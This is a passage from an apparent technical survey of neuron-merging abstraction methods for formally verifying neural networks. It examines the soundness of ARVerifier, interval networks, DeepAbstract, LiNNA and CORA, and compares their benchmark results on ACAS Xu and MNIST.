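Like the CEGAR-NN paper, the ARVerifier paper does not mention adjusting negative ACAS Xu inputs before merging in the first hidden layer. It also does not report whether the answers were the same with and without ARVerifier.

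### Where the overhead comes from

On the smaller networks, ARVerifier slowed the two faster backends. Verinet's average time rose from 6.18 to 10.82 seconds on ACAS Xu, and from 0.15 to 3.21 seconds on the two-layer MNIST network at δ = 0.02. Before the backend starts, ARVerifier preprocesses the network, runs the attack, computes every neuron's limits and compares pairs. If preprocessing splits a layer of 256 neurons into 256 inc and 256 dec copies, that layer has 65,280 possible pairs. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this preparation and to verifying the network again after each refinement.

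The verification itself can also get slower. With Marabou, the average time on the two-layer network at δ = 0.02 rose from 34.6 to 58.7 seconds. Building the smaller network accounts for at most about two seconds of that increase, since a complete run of ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN on the same queries averaged 2.18 seconds.

The likely reason is that the merged network was, on average, larger than the original. In the runs with Verinet, the first network for these queries averaged 560 neurons, while the original has 512 hidden neurons, so merging had not removed all the copies that preprocessing added. The average was 267 on ACAS Xu, compared with 300 in the original, and 1,473 on the six-layer MNIST network at δ = 0.05, compared with 1,536. That 4% reduction on MNIST seems too small to explain why Verinet solved 15 of those queries instead of 10. The paper does not report the number of refinements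 or the sizes of the final networks, which might explain the gain.

α,β-CROWN has even less to gain from removing a few neurons. As Li and colleagues describe, verifiers of this kind keep the whole network and refine the linear bounds on individual neurons, processing thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU. Merging can widen a neuron's range, which loosens those bounds and may require more case splits.

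ARVerifier could avoid much of the overhead by checking, before merging any neurons, whether its attack or DeepPoly's bounds already settle the query. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then propagates bounds without case splits, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track of the 2026 competition.

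## Merging neurons without sorting them by effect

Sorting neurons into inc and dec ensures that merging can only raise the output, but it enlarges the network before merging and ties the abstract network to a single property. Without this sorting, a merge can raise or lower the output, so a sound method has to bound the error in both directions. It can derive these bounds from the weights, from sample data or by bound propagation.

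### Interval neural networks

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons to form an interval neural network, in which each connection has a range of weights and each neuron has a range of biases. Any values in these ranges are allowed, so one input can produce a set of possible outputs. The abstraction is sound if, for every input, this set contains the original network's output.

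Suppose the neurons in a group A merge into one neuron, and so do the neurons in a group B in the next layer. The weight from A to B then has the range

[ |A| · min w(u, v), |A| · max w(u, v) ],

where |A| is the number of neurons in A, and the minimum and maximum cover every u in A and v in B. The factor |A| is necessary because one neuron now does the work of several. If two neurons each have the value 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, they contribute 2 to the next layer, but a single neuron with weight 1 would contribute only 1.

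The three-neuron network from the CEGAR-NN sections shows how a merge works:

y = 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging v₁ and v₃ gives a neuron with incoming weights in [1, 2] and [−3, −2] and an outgoing weight in 2·[4, 5] = [8, 10]. On the input (1, 0), v₁ is 1 and v₃ is 2, so they contribute 5 + 8 = 13. The merged neuron can have any value from 1 to 2, so it contributes between 8 and 20. Adding 12 from v₂ puts the output between 20 and 32. The original output is 25, and CEGAR-NN's merge of the same pair gives 30.

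In the soundness proof, the merged neuron takes the average of the original values, here 1.5. An outgoing weight of 13/1.5 ≈ 8.67, which lies within [8, 10], then reproduces the original contribution. Such a weight always exists if the original values are non-negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step too generally, for all real numbers, but it is only needed for ReLU outputs, which are non-negative.

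The abstraction fails for tanh, although they also expect it to extend easily to other activation functions. Suppose two tanh neurons have values 0.5 and −0.5, with weights 1 and 2 to one output and 2 and 1 to another. The outputs are −0.5 and 0.5. After merging, both weights lie in [2, 4], so the two outputs always have the same sign and the merged network cannot produce the original pair. According to Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023), later interval methods do cover tanh.

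Interval networks need no preprocessing, allow any number of outputs and give both a lower and an upper limit for each, but they are less accurate than CEGAR-NN. CEGAR-NN adds up the outgoing weights of the merged neurons, while an interval network multiplies the smallest and largest of these weights by the number of neurons to get a range. If two identical neurons have outgoing weights 1 and 3, CEGAR-NN merges them exactly, with weight 4, while the interval network gives the merged neuron the range [2, 6].

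### What the backend must support

A verifier built for fixed weights cannot check an interval network directly. If each weight were treated as an unknown, the constraints would be nonlinear, because they would multiply the weight by the unknown value of a neuron. But if a neuron's value x is non-negative and its weight lies between w_l and w_u, their product can be anything from w_l·x to w_u·x, so two linear inequalities can replace the unknown weight.

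Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use this to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with value x′, the constraints are

Σ w_l x + b_l ≤ x′ and 0 ≤ x′,

x′ ≤ Σ w_u x + b_u + Mq and x′ ≤ M(1 − q),

where q is 0 or 1 and M is at least as large as any sum entering a neuron. If q = 0, x′ lies between the lower and upper sums. If q = 1, x′ is 0. An optimiser such as Gurobi then finds the highest and lowest possible outputs.

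This encoding fails for negative inputs, although the merge itself does not. In the absolute-value network y = R(x) + R(−x), the merged neuron has an incoming weight in [−1, 1] and an outgoing weight of 2. At x = −1, the interval network allows outputs from 0 to 2, which include the correct value of 1. But the constraints require x′ ≥ 1 and either x′ ≤ −1 or x′ ≤ 0, so they have no solution. They exclude every other negative input in the same way, so the optimiser reports a maximum of 0 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0. Shifting the inputs so that they start at 0, as in the repair for CEGAR-NN, solves the problem.

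Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal ran their experiments on ACAS Xu networks and reported one network in detail. They merged neurons into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract nodes, using 30 random groupings for each size. Gurobi never finished on the unmerged network. It finished on the merged networks, but its running time rose steeply with the number of nodes. The upper limit on the output fell as the number of nodes increased, and with two nodes it varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping.

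These runs show that merging makes the computation feasible, but not that the resulting ranges are narrow enough to prove a property. The method has no refinement step, so it cannot settle a query when the range is too wide. According to Ladner and Althoff, a later interval method reduced ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but its output sets had a radius of up to 10¹⁷, far too wide to verify the specifications.

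### DeepAbstract: clustering neurons by their values on data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons that take similar values on sample inputs. It runs the inputs through the network and records each neuron's values as a vector. Within each layer, k-means clustering groups neurons whose vectors are close. The method keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each cluster as the representative, deletes the others and adds their outgoing weights to the representative's. The representative's incoming weights do not change.

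Ashok and colleagues choose the number of clusters one layer at a time, from first to last. In each layer, they use binary search to look for the smallest number that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold.

If all the neurons in a cluster have the same value on an input, the merge does not change the output. Otherwise, the output can move in either direction. Take the network

y = R(x) + R(2x − 1),

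with x = 1 as the only sample. Both neurons have the value 1 there, so they form a cluster. Keeping the first gives 2R(x). At x = 0.5, the output rises from 0.5 to 1, but at x = 2 it falls from 5 to 4. If the query is whether y can exceed 4.5 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, a backend returns UNSAT for the merged network even though the property fails on the original.

The merged network is therefore not an over-approximation, and Ashok and colleagues need a further step to carry a proof back to the original. They first compute bounds on the merged network with DeepPoly. They then widen these bounds layer by layer, using the distance ε between each cluster's neurons and its representative. The upper limits of a layer become

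û = max(0, W₊(û′ + ε) + W₋(l̂′ − ε) + b),

where W₊ and W₋ hold the positive and negative weights of the merged network, b holds the biases, and û′ and l̂′ are the widened limits of the preceding layer. The lower limits swap the roles of û′ + ε and l̂′ − ε, and the output layer omits the maximum.

In their example, DeepPoly finds that one output lies in [5, 13] and the other in [0, 4], so the first is always larger on the merged network. Widening turns these ranges into [5 − 2ε, 13 + 2ε] and [−ε, 4 + ε]. The proof also holds for the original network if 5 − 2ε > 4 + ε, so ε must be less than 1/3.

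Ashok and colleagues describe this procedure as sound, but they measure ε only on the sample inputs. In the network R(x) + R(2x − 1), ε is 0 because the two neurons agree on the only sample. For 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, the upper limit after widening by ε is therefore 4, although the original network's output reaches 5.

Even a correct ε would not be enough, because outgoing weights can cancel. Suppose two neurons in a cluster have outgoing weights 1 and −1. The merged weight is 0, so ε disappears from the formula and the widened limits are both 0, but the original output is the difference between the two neurons, which can be as large as ε.

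Both problems are straightforward to fix. First, ε must hold for every input that P allows, which bound propagation on the difference between the two neurons can ensure. Second, each removed neuron's ε must be multiplied by the absolute value of that neuron's own outgoing weight before any weights cancel.

### How many neurons DeepAbstract removed

Ashok and colleagues tested the method on MNIST classifiers, allowing test accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. In networks with six hidden layers, clustering removed 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, 39.9% when each had 300 and 61.7% when each had 1,000. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the largest original network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the merged one. This result applies only to the merged network, so it would be useful if that network replaced the original in practice.

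Carrying proofs back allowed far fewer merges. The next test used a network with six layers of 300 neurons and robustness queries for 200 images:

| Neurons removed | Images proved robust for the original | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 min |
| 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

With 19.4% of the neurons removed, DeepPoly proved robustness for 196 images on the merged network, but none of these proofs transferred to the original network because the widened limits were too loose. The same architecture could lose twice as many neurons with almost no effect on accuracy, so a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that a proof will transfer. Because the procedure measures ε on samples, the 195 successes are not strict proofs.

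DeepAbstract doesn't refine the merged network after a failed proof, although Ashok and colleagues suggest doing so where the widened limits are loosest. Their clustering works with any activation function, but their method for carrying proofs back to the original network covers only ReLU.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

DeepAbstract merges neurons only if their values are close, so if one neuron always has twice the value of another, it keeps both, although one would be enough. LiNNA, a tool introduced in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023), removes this kind of redundancy by replacing a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons in its layer. Křetínský and Mohr also helped develop DeepAbstract.

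LiNNA keeps a set of neurons called the basis. Suppose neuron i is approximately equal to Σ α_j v_j, summed over the basis. LiNNA then deletes neuron i and adds α_j·w(i, s) to the weight from each basis neuron j to each neuron s in the next layer.

In the paper's example, a hidden layer of three neurons feeds two outputs. The outgoing weights are (1, 2) for n₁, (−1, 3) for n₂ and (−2, 1) for n₃. Suppose n₁ = 2n₂ + n₃. Deleting n₁ changes the weights of n₂ to (−1 + 2·1, 3 + 2·2) = (1, 7) and those of n₃ to (−2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (−1, 3). If n₂ = 1 and n₃ = 3, then n₁ = 5, and the original and reduced networks both output −2 and 16.

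LiNNA finds the coefficients by least squares, minimising the squared difference between the neuron and its replacement over the sample inputs. The simplest way to choose the basis is to keep the neurons whose values vary most across the samples. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, this took about 1 second, compared with 47 seconds for a greedy search that removes neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal causes the smallest error. The greedy search was usually slightly more accurate.

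Real neurons are rarely exact combinations of one another, so Chau and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. If each replaced neuron is within ε of its combination, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

b(1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here L is the number of layers, ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, η caps the weight that the replacements add, and λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU). The limit grows quickly with depth. With five layers, ‖W‖ = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is 8.

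The formula applies only to inputs on which every replaced neuron is within ε of its combination. LiNNA measures this distance on samples, but it can be larger on new inputs. In the paper's results for a network with 30% of its neurons removed, some neurons had larger errors on test images than on any of the images used to build the abstraction, though the average error was much smaller.

The derivation has another gap, because η adds up the coefficients with their signs. For example, coefficients α₁ = 3 and α₂ = −3 cancel and contribute nothing to η. But if earlier replacements raise the first basis neuron by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1, the combination changes by 0.6. Using absolute values in η would close this gap but loosen the limit.

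LiNNA is therefore not sound as a basis for verification, and Chau and colleagues did not connect it to a verifier. They designed it to shrink networks in general and evaluated it by accuracy. On MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons, it removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. It works with any activation function whose slope is bounded, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

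Unlike DeepAbstract, LiNNA uses counterexamples to refine the network. In the experiments, a counterexample is an image that the smaller network labels differently from the original. Chau and colleagues compare three rules for choosing which neuron to restore:

- The difference rule restores the neuron that is furthest from its combination on this image.
- The gradient rule also considers how much each neuron affects the output.
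- The look-ahead rule tries every removed neuron and restores the one that helps most.

They removed half the neurons from several MNIST networks and corrected 1,000 wrongly labelled images for each. The look-ahead rule typically restored only one or two neurons per image but took 4 seconds on average. The difference rule took less than a second but restored more neurons.

The difference rule nevertheless gave the best accuracy on test images. In some cases, removing an extra 10% of the neurons and then restoring them with this rule gave a more accurate network than stopping earlier. This is a reason to merge aggressively and refine later, although accuracy on test images is a different goal from proving a property.

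### Merging by bounds in CORA

Ladner and Althoff take their error limits from bound propagation, which makes them valid for every allowed input. Their method is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that computes which values a system can reach. It groups neurons in the same layer if their limits all lie within a distance δ of a common value. It then deletes the whole group and adds the group's possible contribution to the biases of the next layer. If a neuron s in that layer has bias b_s, its new bias is the interval

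b_s + Σ_{i in group} w(i, s)·[l_i, u_i],

where l_i and u_i are the limits of neuron i.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The network has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output y, and all its biases are 0. Three inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the fourth is always 1.

| Neuron | Limits | Outgoing weight |
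|---|---|---|
| v₁ | [0, 0] | 1 |
| v₂ | [0, 0] | 1 |
| v₃ | [0.09, 0.11] | −5 |
| v₄ | [0.18, 0.22] | −5 |
| v₅ | [1.4, 2] | 1 |

The first three neurons have similar limits, so they form a group. Their total contribution to y is 1·0 + 1·0 − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]. Deleting them leaves

y = −5v₄ + v₅ + b, with b in [−0.55, −0.45].

When all four inputs are 1, v₄ is 0.2 and v₅ is 1.7, so the reduced network allows any output from 0.15 to 0.25, which includes the original network's output of 0.2. Over the whole input range, interval arithmetic gives [−1.1, −0.9] + [1.4, 2] + [−0.55, −0.45] = [−0.25, 0.65]. The paper prints [−0.05, 0.45], which is an arithmetic error. The query is whether y can be negative. Interval arithmetic alone cannot settle this, so the backend has to account for how v₄ and v₅ vary together.

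The error depends only on the width of each neuron's own limits and on its outgoing weights, not on the group's common value or how similar the neurons are, so the method in effect replaces each neuron separately. Ladner and Althoff allow groups around arbitrary values only if they contain more than one neuron, but a single neuron with equally narrow limits would be just as safe to remove.

This makes the operation very similar to NARv's Freeze, except that CORA keeps both limits of each neuron, so it needs no classes and works with several outputs at once. Like Freeze, it is sound in every layer, and it covers any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

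### Choosing the groups and refining

Ladner and Althoff form groups in two ways. Static groups collect neurons near the values at which the activation function levels off (0 for ReLU, 0 and 1 for sigmoid, and −1 and 1 for tanh). With δ = 0, a static ReLU group contains only neurons that are inactive on every allowed input, so removing them causes no error. Dynamic groups form around the midpoints of the neurons' limits, and they suit convolutional networks, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values.

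CORA reduces the network during verification. Before processing a layer, it uses interval arithmetic to estimate the neurons' bounds from the preceding layer and removes the neurons that qualify. It then applies a more precise method, which needs more computation, to only the remaining neurons.

A binary search finds the δ that keeps a chosen share ρ of the neurons, so the user does not have to set δ. Ladner and Althoff call ρ the "reduction rate", but the DeepAbstract and LiNNA papers use that term for the share removed. CORA starts with a small ρ and raises it if verification fails. At ρ = 100%, it verifies the original network. CORA does not use counterexamples to guide this process, so raising ρ may restore neurons that had nothing to do with the failure.

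A reduced network is valid only for the input set used to compute the limits and for subsets of that set. A different image therefore needs a new reduced network, but a verifier that splits one input range into smaller parts can use the same reduced network for all of them.

### Results with CORA

At a perturbation of 0.01, three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons kept 5% to 15% of their neurons on average after merging. CORA still verified every image it had verified on the original networks. Three CIFAR-10 networks kept about 10% of their neurons.

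More aggressive merging eventually makes some proofs fail. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons and a perturbation of 0.005, merging with δ = 0.005 left 42% of the neurons, and CORA still verified every image it had verified on the original network. With δ = 0.1, 24% of the neurons remained, but CORA verified only 69% of those images.

On the ReLU version of this network, the method kept between 55% and 56% of the neurons for every δ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the removed neurons were inactive over the whole input range, so the method removed them at every tolerance. Complete verifiers such as Marabou don't need to split on these neurons anyway, so a large drop in a ReLU network's neuron count may reduce the search much less than the drop suggests.

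The time savings are clearer in CORA itself, because its computation grows with the size of each layer. For a convolutional sigmoid network for MNIST, reducing both the network and its input cut the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Merging similar pixels reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average.

ACAS Xu was harder. For one property, 61% of the neurons remained and the average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Of these tests, only this one split the input range to reach a proof. The image experiments measure success against what CORA can prove on the original network without splitting, so they do not show how merging affects queries that need a long search.

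### Producing checkable proofs

An UNSAT answer is only as reliable as the program that produced it, as Marabou's errors in the CLEVEREST experiments showed. One version of Marabou can produce a proof of its answer for a separate, simpler program to check. But these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and they cover only the network that Marabou was given.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose a two-part proof for networks reduced by CORA. One part shows that the query on the reduced network is UNSAT, and the other shows that this implies the query on the original network is also UNSAT.

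Marabou can produce the first part once it accepts interval biases. One way is to replace the equation for a neuron with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. In the example above, these would be

−5v₄ + v₅ − 0.55 ≤ y ≤ −5v₄ + v₅ − 0.45.

The other way is to add an extra input for each interval bias, restrict it to that interval and connect it directly to the neuron with weight 1. This adds variables, whereas the first way adds inequalities.

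The second part of the proof goes through the network layer by layer. The checker confirms that the remaining weights are the original ones and that each new bias interval equals the removed neurons' weights multiplied by those neurons' limits. These calculations are simple enough for the checker to use exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors. The removed neurons' limits must also be correct, which the checker can confirm with interval arithmetic.

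The refinement loop first verifies each reduced network without recording a proof. It produces both parts of the proof only once the answer is UNSAT, which avoids the overhead of recording failed attempts.

The design should produce shorter proofs because the reduced network has fewer neurons to split on. Elboher, Isac and colleagues describe it as work in progress and have not yet implemented or measured it. If most of the removed ReLU neurons would never have needed a split, the proofs may shrink less than the networks do.

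### Computing provably sufficient explanations

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use CORA's merging to explain a classifier's decisions. A set of input features, such as pixels, is a sufficient explanation if keeping their values fixed guarantees that no change to the other features within a distance ε can change the predicted class. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature would break this guarantee.

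The standard algorithm starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn. Each attempt requires a robustness query in which the feature being tested and those already removed can vary. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it needs 784 queries.

Bassan and colleagues run these queries on reduced networks:

1. Build a reduced network that keeps 10% of the neurons.
2. Check whether the decision is still guaranteed without the feature. If it is, remove the feature from the explanation and go on to the next one.
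3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample and run it on the original network. If it changes the original's decision, the feature has to stay.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, keep another 10% of the neurons and return to step 2.

The counterexample determines whether to refine but not which neurons to restore. Keeping a larger share of neurons does not guarantee a more accurate network, because CORA might merge different neurons when it merges again. Bassan and colleagues therefore allow each refined network to merge only neurons that the previous one had merged, so its output range never widens.

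Every explanation found on a reduced network is also sufficient for the original, so the user can stop at any time. If both algorithms run to the end, they return the same explanation. Proving that it is minimal also requires a backend that settles every query, which bound propagation alone cannot guarantee.

The tests used 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a dataset of German traffic signs). The MNIST and GTSRB networks used sigmoid neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network used ReLU. The last two columns give the average explanation size in pixels, with each run limited to 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

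| Dataset | Average time, original network | Average time, with merging | Size at time limit, original network | Size at time limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Merging reduced the average time by 41%, 36% and 56%. Merging works well for computing explanations because the early queries are easy. Only a few pixels can vary in these queries, so each neuron's values stay within a narrow range and removing neurons causes little error. The algorithm also starts with the pixels that affect the output least. Later queries let more pixels vary and need larger networks.

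Adjusting the network's size during the run helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the best fixed size kept 50% of the neurons and left 286 pixels in the explanation at the time limit, compared with 204 for the adaptive method. On CIFAR-10, a fixed network with 90% of the neurons left 311 pixels, almost the same as the adaptive method's 308, so most of the gain came from removing the first tenth of the neurons.

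Two existing methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, rarely found sufficient explanations. Anchors succeeded on 25% of the MNIST images, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the GTSRB images, and SIS on 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while guaranteeing sufficiency still takes minutes on MNIST and nearly three hours on GTSRB.

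## What direct comparisons measured

Two studies each ran several merging tools on the same queries with the same backend. Liu and colleagues compared NARv with CEGAR-NN using Marabou, and *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* compares ARVerifier with NARv and CEGAR-NN using Verinet. In each study, the winning tool's developers chose the queries, time limit and settings, and they knew their own program best. Neither study included residual reasoning, CLEVEREST or CEGARETTE, so the results can't be used to rank all the methods.

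### NARv against CEGAR-NN

Liu and colleagues ran 900 robustness queries on the ACAS Xu networks for each of four values of δ, with a limit of one hour per query. They tested CEGAR-NN with both of its stopping rules. Each cell gives the number of queries solved, followed by the average time in seconds:

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (49.8) | 892 (629) | 884 (1,373) |
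| 0.02 | 881 (88.1) | 815 (1,185) | 731 (1,980) |
| 0.03 | 893 (105) | 497 (2,331) | 368 (2,836) |
| 0.04 | 886 (169) | 327 (2,742) | 233 (3,035) |

At δ = 0.01, all three configurations solved nearly every query, and indicator-guided CEGAR-NN solved four more than NARv. As δ grew, NARv still solved about 98% or more of the queries, while CEGAR-NN timed out on most of them.

The averages are consistent with counting each timeout as the full 3,600 seconds. Subtracting the timeouts at δ = 0.04 leaves an average of about two minutes per solved query for NARv, 21 minutes for indicator-guided CEGAR-NN and 24 minutes for saturation. At δ = 0.01, NARv's 12 timeouts account for 96% of its total time, and it solved the other 888 queries in under two seconds on average. Indicator-guided CEGAR-NN averaged about ten minutes per solved query at the same δ.

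Liu and colleagues describe NARv as 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN. They divided the difference between the two tools' average times by NARv's average, so CEGAR-NN took 12.6 to 27.6 times as long.

The final networks also differed greatly in size. These are the average numbers of hidden neurons for the queries that each tool solved, compared with 300 in the original networks:

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
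|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

NARv's final networks were 10% to 30% smaller than the originals, while CEGAR-NN's were two to three times as large because of its preprocessing.

NARv clearly outperformed CEGAR-NN on these queries, but it may not have outperformed Marabou, its own backend. Liu and colleagues did not run Marabou alone on them. In the 2020 experiments, Marabou alone had solved nearly all the ACAS Xu robustness queries, though with a much longer time limit.

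### Why saturation did worse than in 2020

Elboher and colleagues found in 2020 that CEGAR-NN was almost always faster with saturation than with indicator-guided abstraction. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, saturation was slower on average and solved fewer queries at every δ. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two studies used different time limits, different values of δ and possibly different kinds of query.

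A short time limit puts saturation at a disadvantage because it starts with far fewer neurons than the final network requires. A saturated ACAS Xu network has at most 24 hidden neurons, and the final networks at δ = 0.01 averaged 828, so the loop had to restore about 800. If each round restored one neuron, a one-hour limit would allow 4.5 seconds per round, while the 20-hour limit used in 2020 would allow 90 seconds. Zhao and colleagues found that the implementation often restores many neurons at once, which reduces the number of rounds. Indicator-guided abstraction still has fewer neurons to restore because it starts from a larger network.

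The choice of δ affects how many queries are SAT. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all queries were SAT at δ = 0.1, the value used in the 2020 robustness experiment. A genuine counterexample can end the loop while the network is still tiny, which favours saturation. More of the properties probably hold when δ is between 0.01 and 0.04, and proving a property requires a network accurate enough to rule out every violation. Liu and colleagues do not report how many answers were SAT, so this explanation remains untested.

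The 2020 experiments also included safety properties, which cover much larger input regions than robustness queries. In a large region, a few sampled inputs are more likely to miss the places where merging does the most damage, so they are less reliable for deciding when to stop merging.

The final network sizes support the view that the queries were different. When Elboher and colleagues compared the two stopping rules, the final networks averaged 268.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs. In the later study, the final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons. Saturation's quick early rounds are more useful when a small network can settle the query.

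### Three merging tools on Verinet

For the second comparison, Liu, Dong and colleagues used the 336 ACAS Xu and MNIST queries on which they had tested ARVerifier's backends, with the same 30-minute limit. The last column below adds their results for Verinet without merging. Each cell again gives the number of queries solved and the average time in seconds:

| Network and δ | ARVerifier | NARv | CEGAR-NN | Verinet alone |
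|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 (10.8) | 186 (9.76) | 186 (83.8) | 186 (6.18) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 25 (3.21) | 25 (2.87) | 25 (16.5) | 25 (0.15) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 | 25 (5.69) | 25 (3.46) | 25 (37.6) | 25 (1.45) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 | 25 (50.4) | 24 (82.1) | 24 (101) | 24 (75.8) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 | 16 (896) | 13 (1,108) | 10 (1,356) | 11 (1,024) |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 23 (176) | 21 (350) | 21 (315) | 21 (290) |
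| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 | 15 (845) | 12 (987) | 10 (1,424) | 10 (1,094) |
| Total solved | 315 | 306 | 301 | 302 |
| Total time | 51,445 s | 65,152 s | 96,826 s | 63,279 s |

On this set, only ARVerifier both solved more queries than Verinet alone and took less time in total. NARv solved four more queries than Verinet but took 3% longer, and CEGAR-NN solved one fewer and took 53% longer.

All the tools solved every query on ACAS Xu and the two-layer MNIST network. NARv was the fastest of the three merging tools there, but Verinet run on its own was faster. The tools differed in queries solved only on the deeper MNIST networks, where ARVerifier solved 79 of 100 queries, NARv 70, Verinet on its own 66 and CEGAR-NN 65. Each row of results for these networks covers only 25 queries, and ARVerifier's lead over NARv is at most three queries in any one row.

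ARVerifier's speed advantage over NARv also depends on the time limit. ARVerifier had nine fewer timeouts, which saved 16,200 seconds, but its total time was only 13,707 seconds shorter. It therefore spent more time in total on solved queries than NARv did, at least partly because it solved more of the hard ones.

Liu, Dong and colleagues report that ARVerifier improves efficiency by 26.64% over NARv and 46.87% over CEGAR-NN. The first figure is the time saved as a percentage of ARVerifier's total time, while the second is a percentage of CEGAR-NN's. Using the slower tool's total time in both cases gives 21.04% and 46.87%.

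The backend mattered more than the choice of merging tool. CEGAR-NN, the weakest merging tool, solved 301 queries in 96,826 seconds with the faster backend, Verinet, while ARVerifier, the strongest, solved 288 of the same queries in 135,125 seconds with the slower Marabou. Using a GPU and no merging, α,β-CROWN solved 316 queries in 39,399 seconds, slightly better than ARVerifier with Verinet.

### Abstract networks larger than the original

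Merging is supposed to give the backend a smaller network, but in this study it often did not. Liu, Dong and colleagues report the average size of the first abstract network, before any refinement:

| Network and δ | Original hidden neurons | ARVerifier | NARv | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 267 | 274 | 986 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 512 | 560 | 533 | 1,834 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 | 512 | 490 | 463 | 1,743 |
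| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 | 1,024 | 998 | 1,132 | 2,453 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 | 1,024 | 987 | 965 | 2,489 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 1,536 | 1,484 | 1,684 | 4,962 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 | 1,536 | 1,473 | 1,379 | 4,627 |

CEGAR-NN's first network was at least 2.4 times as large as the original in every row. These figures must come from indicator-guided abstraction, because saturation leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. NARv's first network was larger than the original in three rows and ARVerifier's in one. Across the seven rows, the original networks total 6,444 neurons, ARVerifier's first networks 6,259 (3% fewer) and NARv's 6,430 (0.2% fewer). These totals are from before refinement, which can only increase them.

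Starting with a smaller network did not reliably give better results. At δ = 0.05, NARv started with smaller networks than ARVerifier on both deeper MNIST classifiers but solved three fewer queries on each. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to NARv's random sample inputs, which they say lead to a poorer first network and more refinements. They do not report the number of refinements, which would test this explanation.

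Neuron counts are also an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to verify, because difficulty depends more on how many neurons are active on some allowed inputs and inactive on others.

Ladner and colleagues explain that Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, replaces neurons that have a fixed state with neurons that don't, which produces an equivalent network that is harder to verify. Merging can also replace fixed neurons with unfixed ones, so a merged network can require more case splits even though it has fewer neurons.

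### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN keeps every neuron and simplifies only how each one behaves. Its method, branch and bound with bound propagation, has four main steps, as Li and colleagues describe:

1. Compute limits for every neuron. If a ReLU neuron could be active or inactive, enclose its output between two straight lines.
2. Combine these lines into a bound on the output. If the bound proves the property, this part of the problem is finished.
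3. Otherwise, look for an input that violates the property on the original network, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none, choose an undecided neuron and create two subproblems, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. Apply the same steps to each.

Each split fixes a neuron's state, which makes the neuron linear and removes its error, so the bounds become more accurate. The property is proved once every subproblem is proved.

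An invented network with one input between −2 and 2 shows how this works:

y = R(x + 2) − 2R(x + 1) + 2R(x) − 2R(x − 1).

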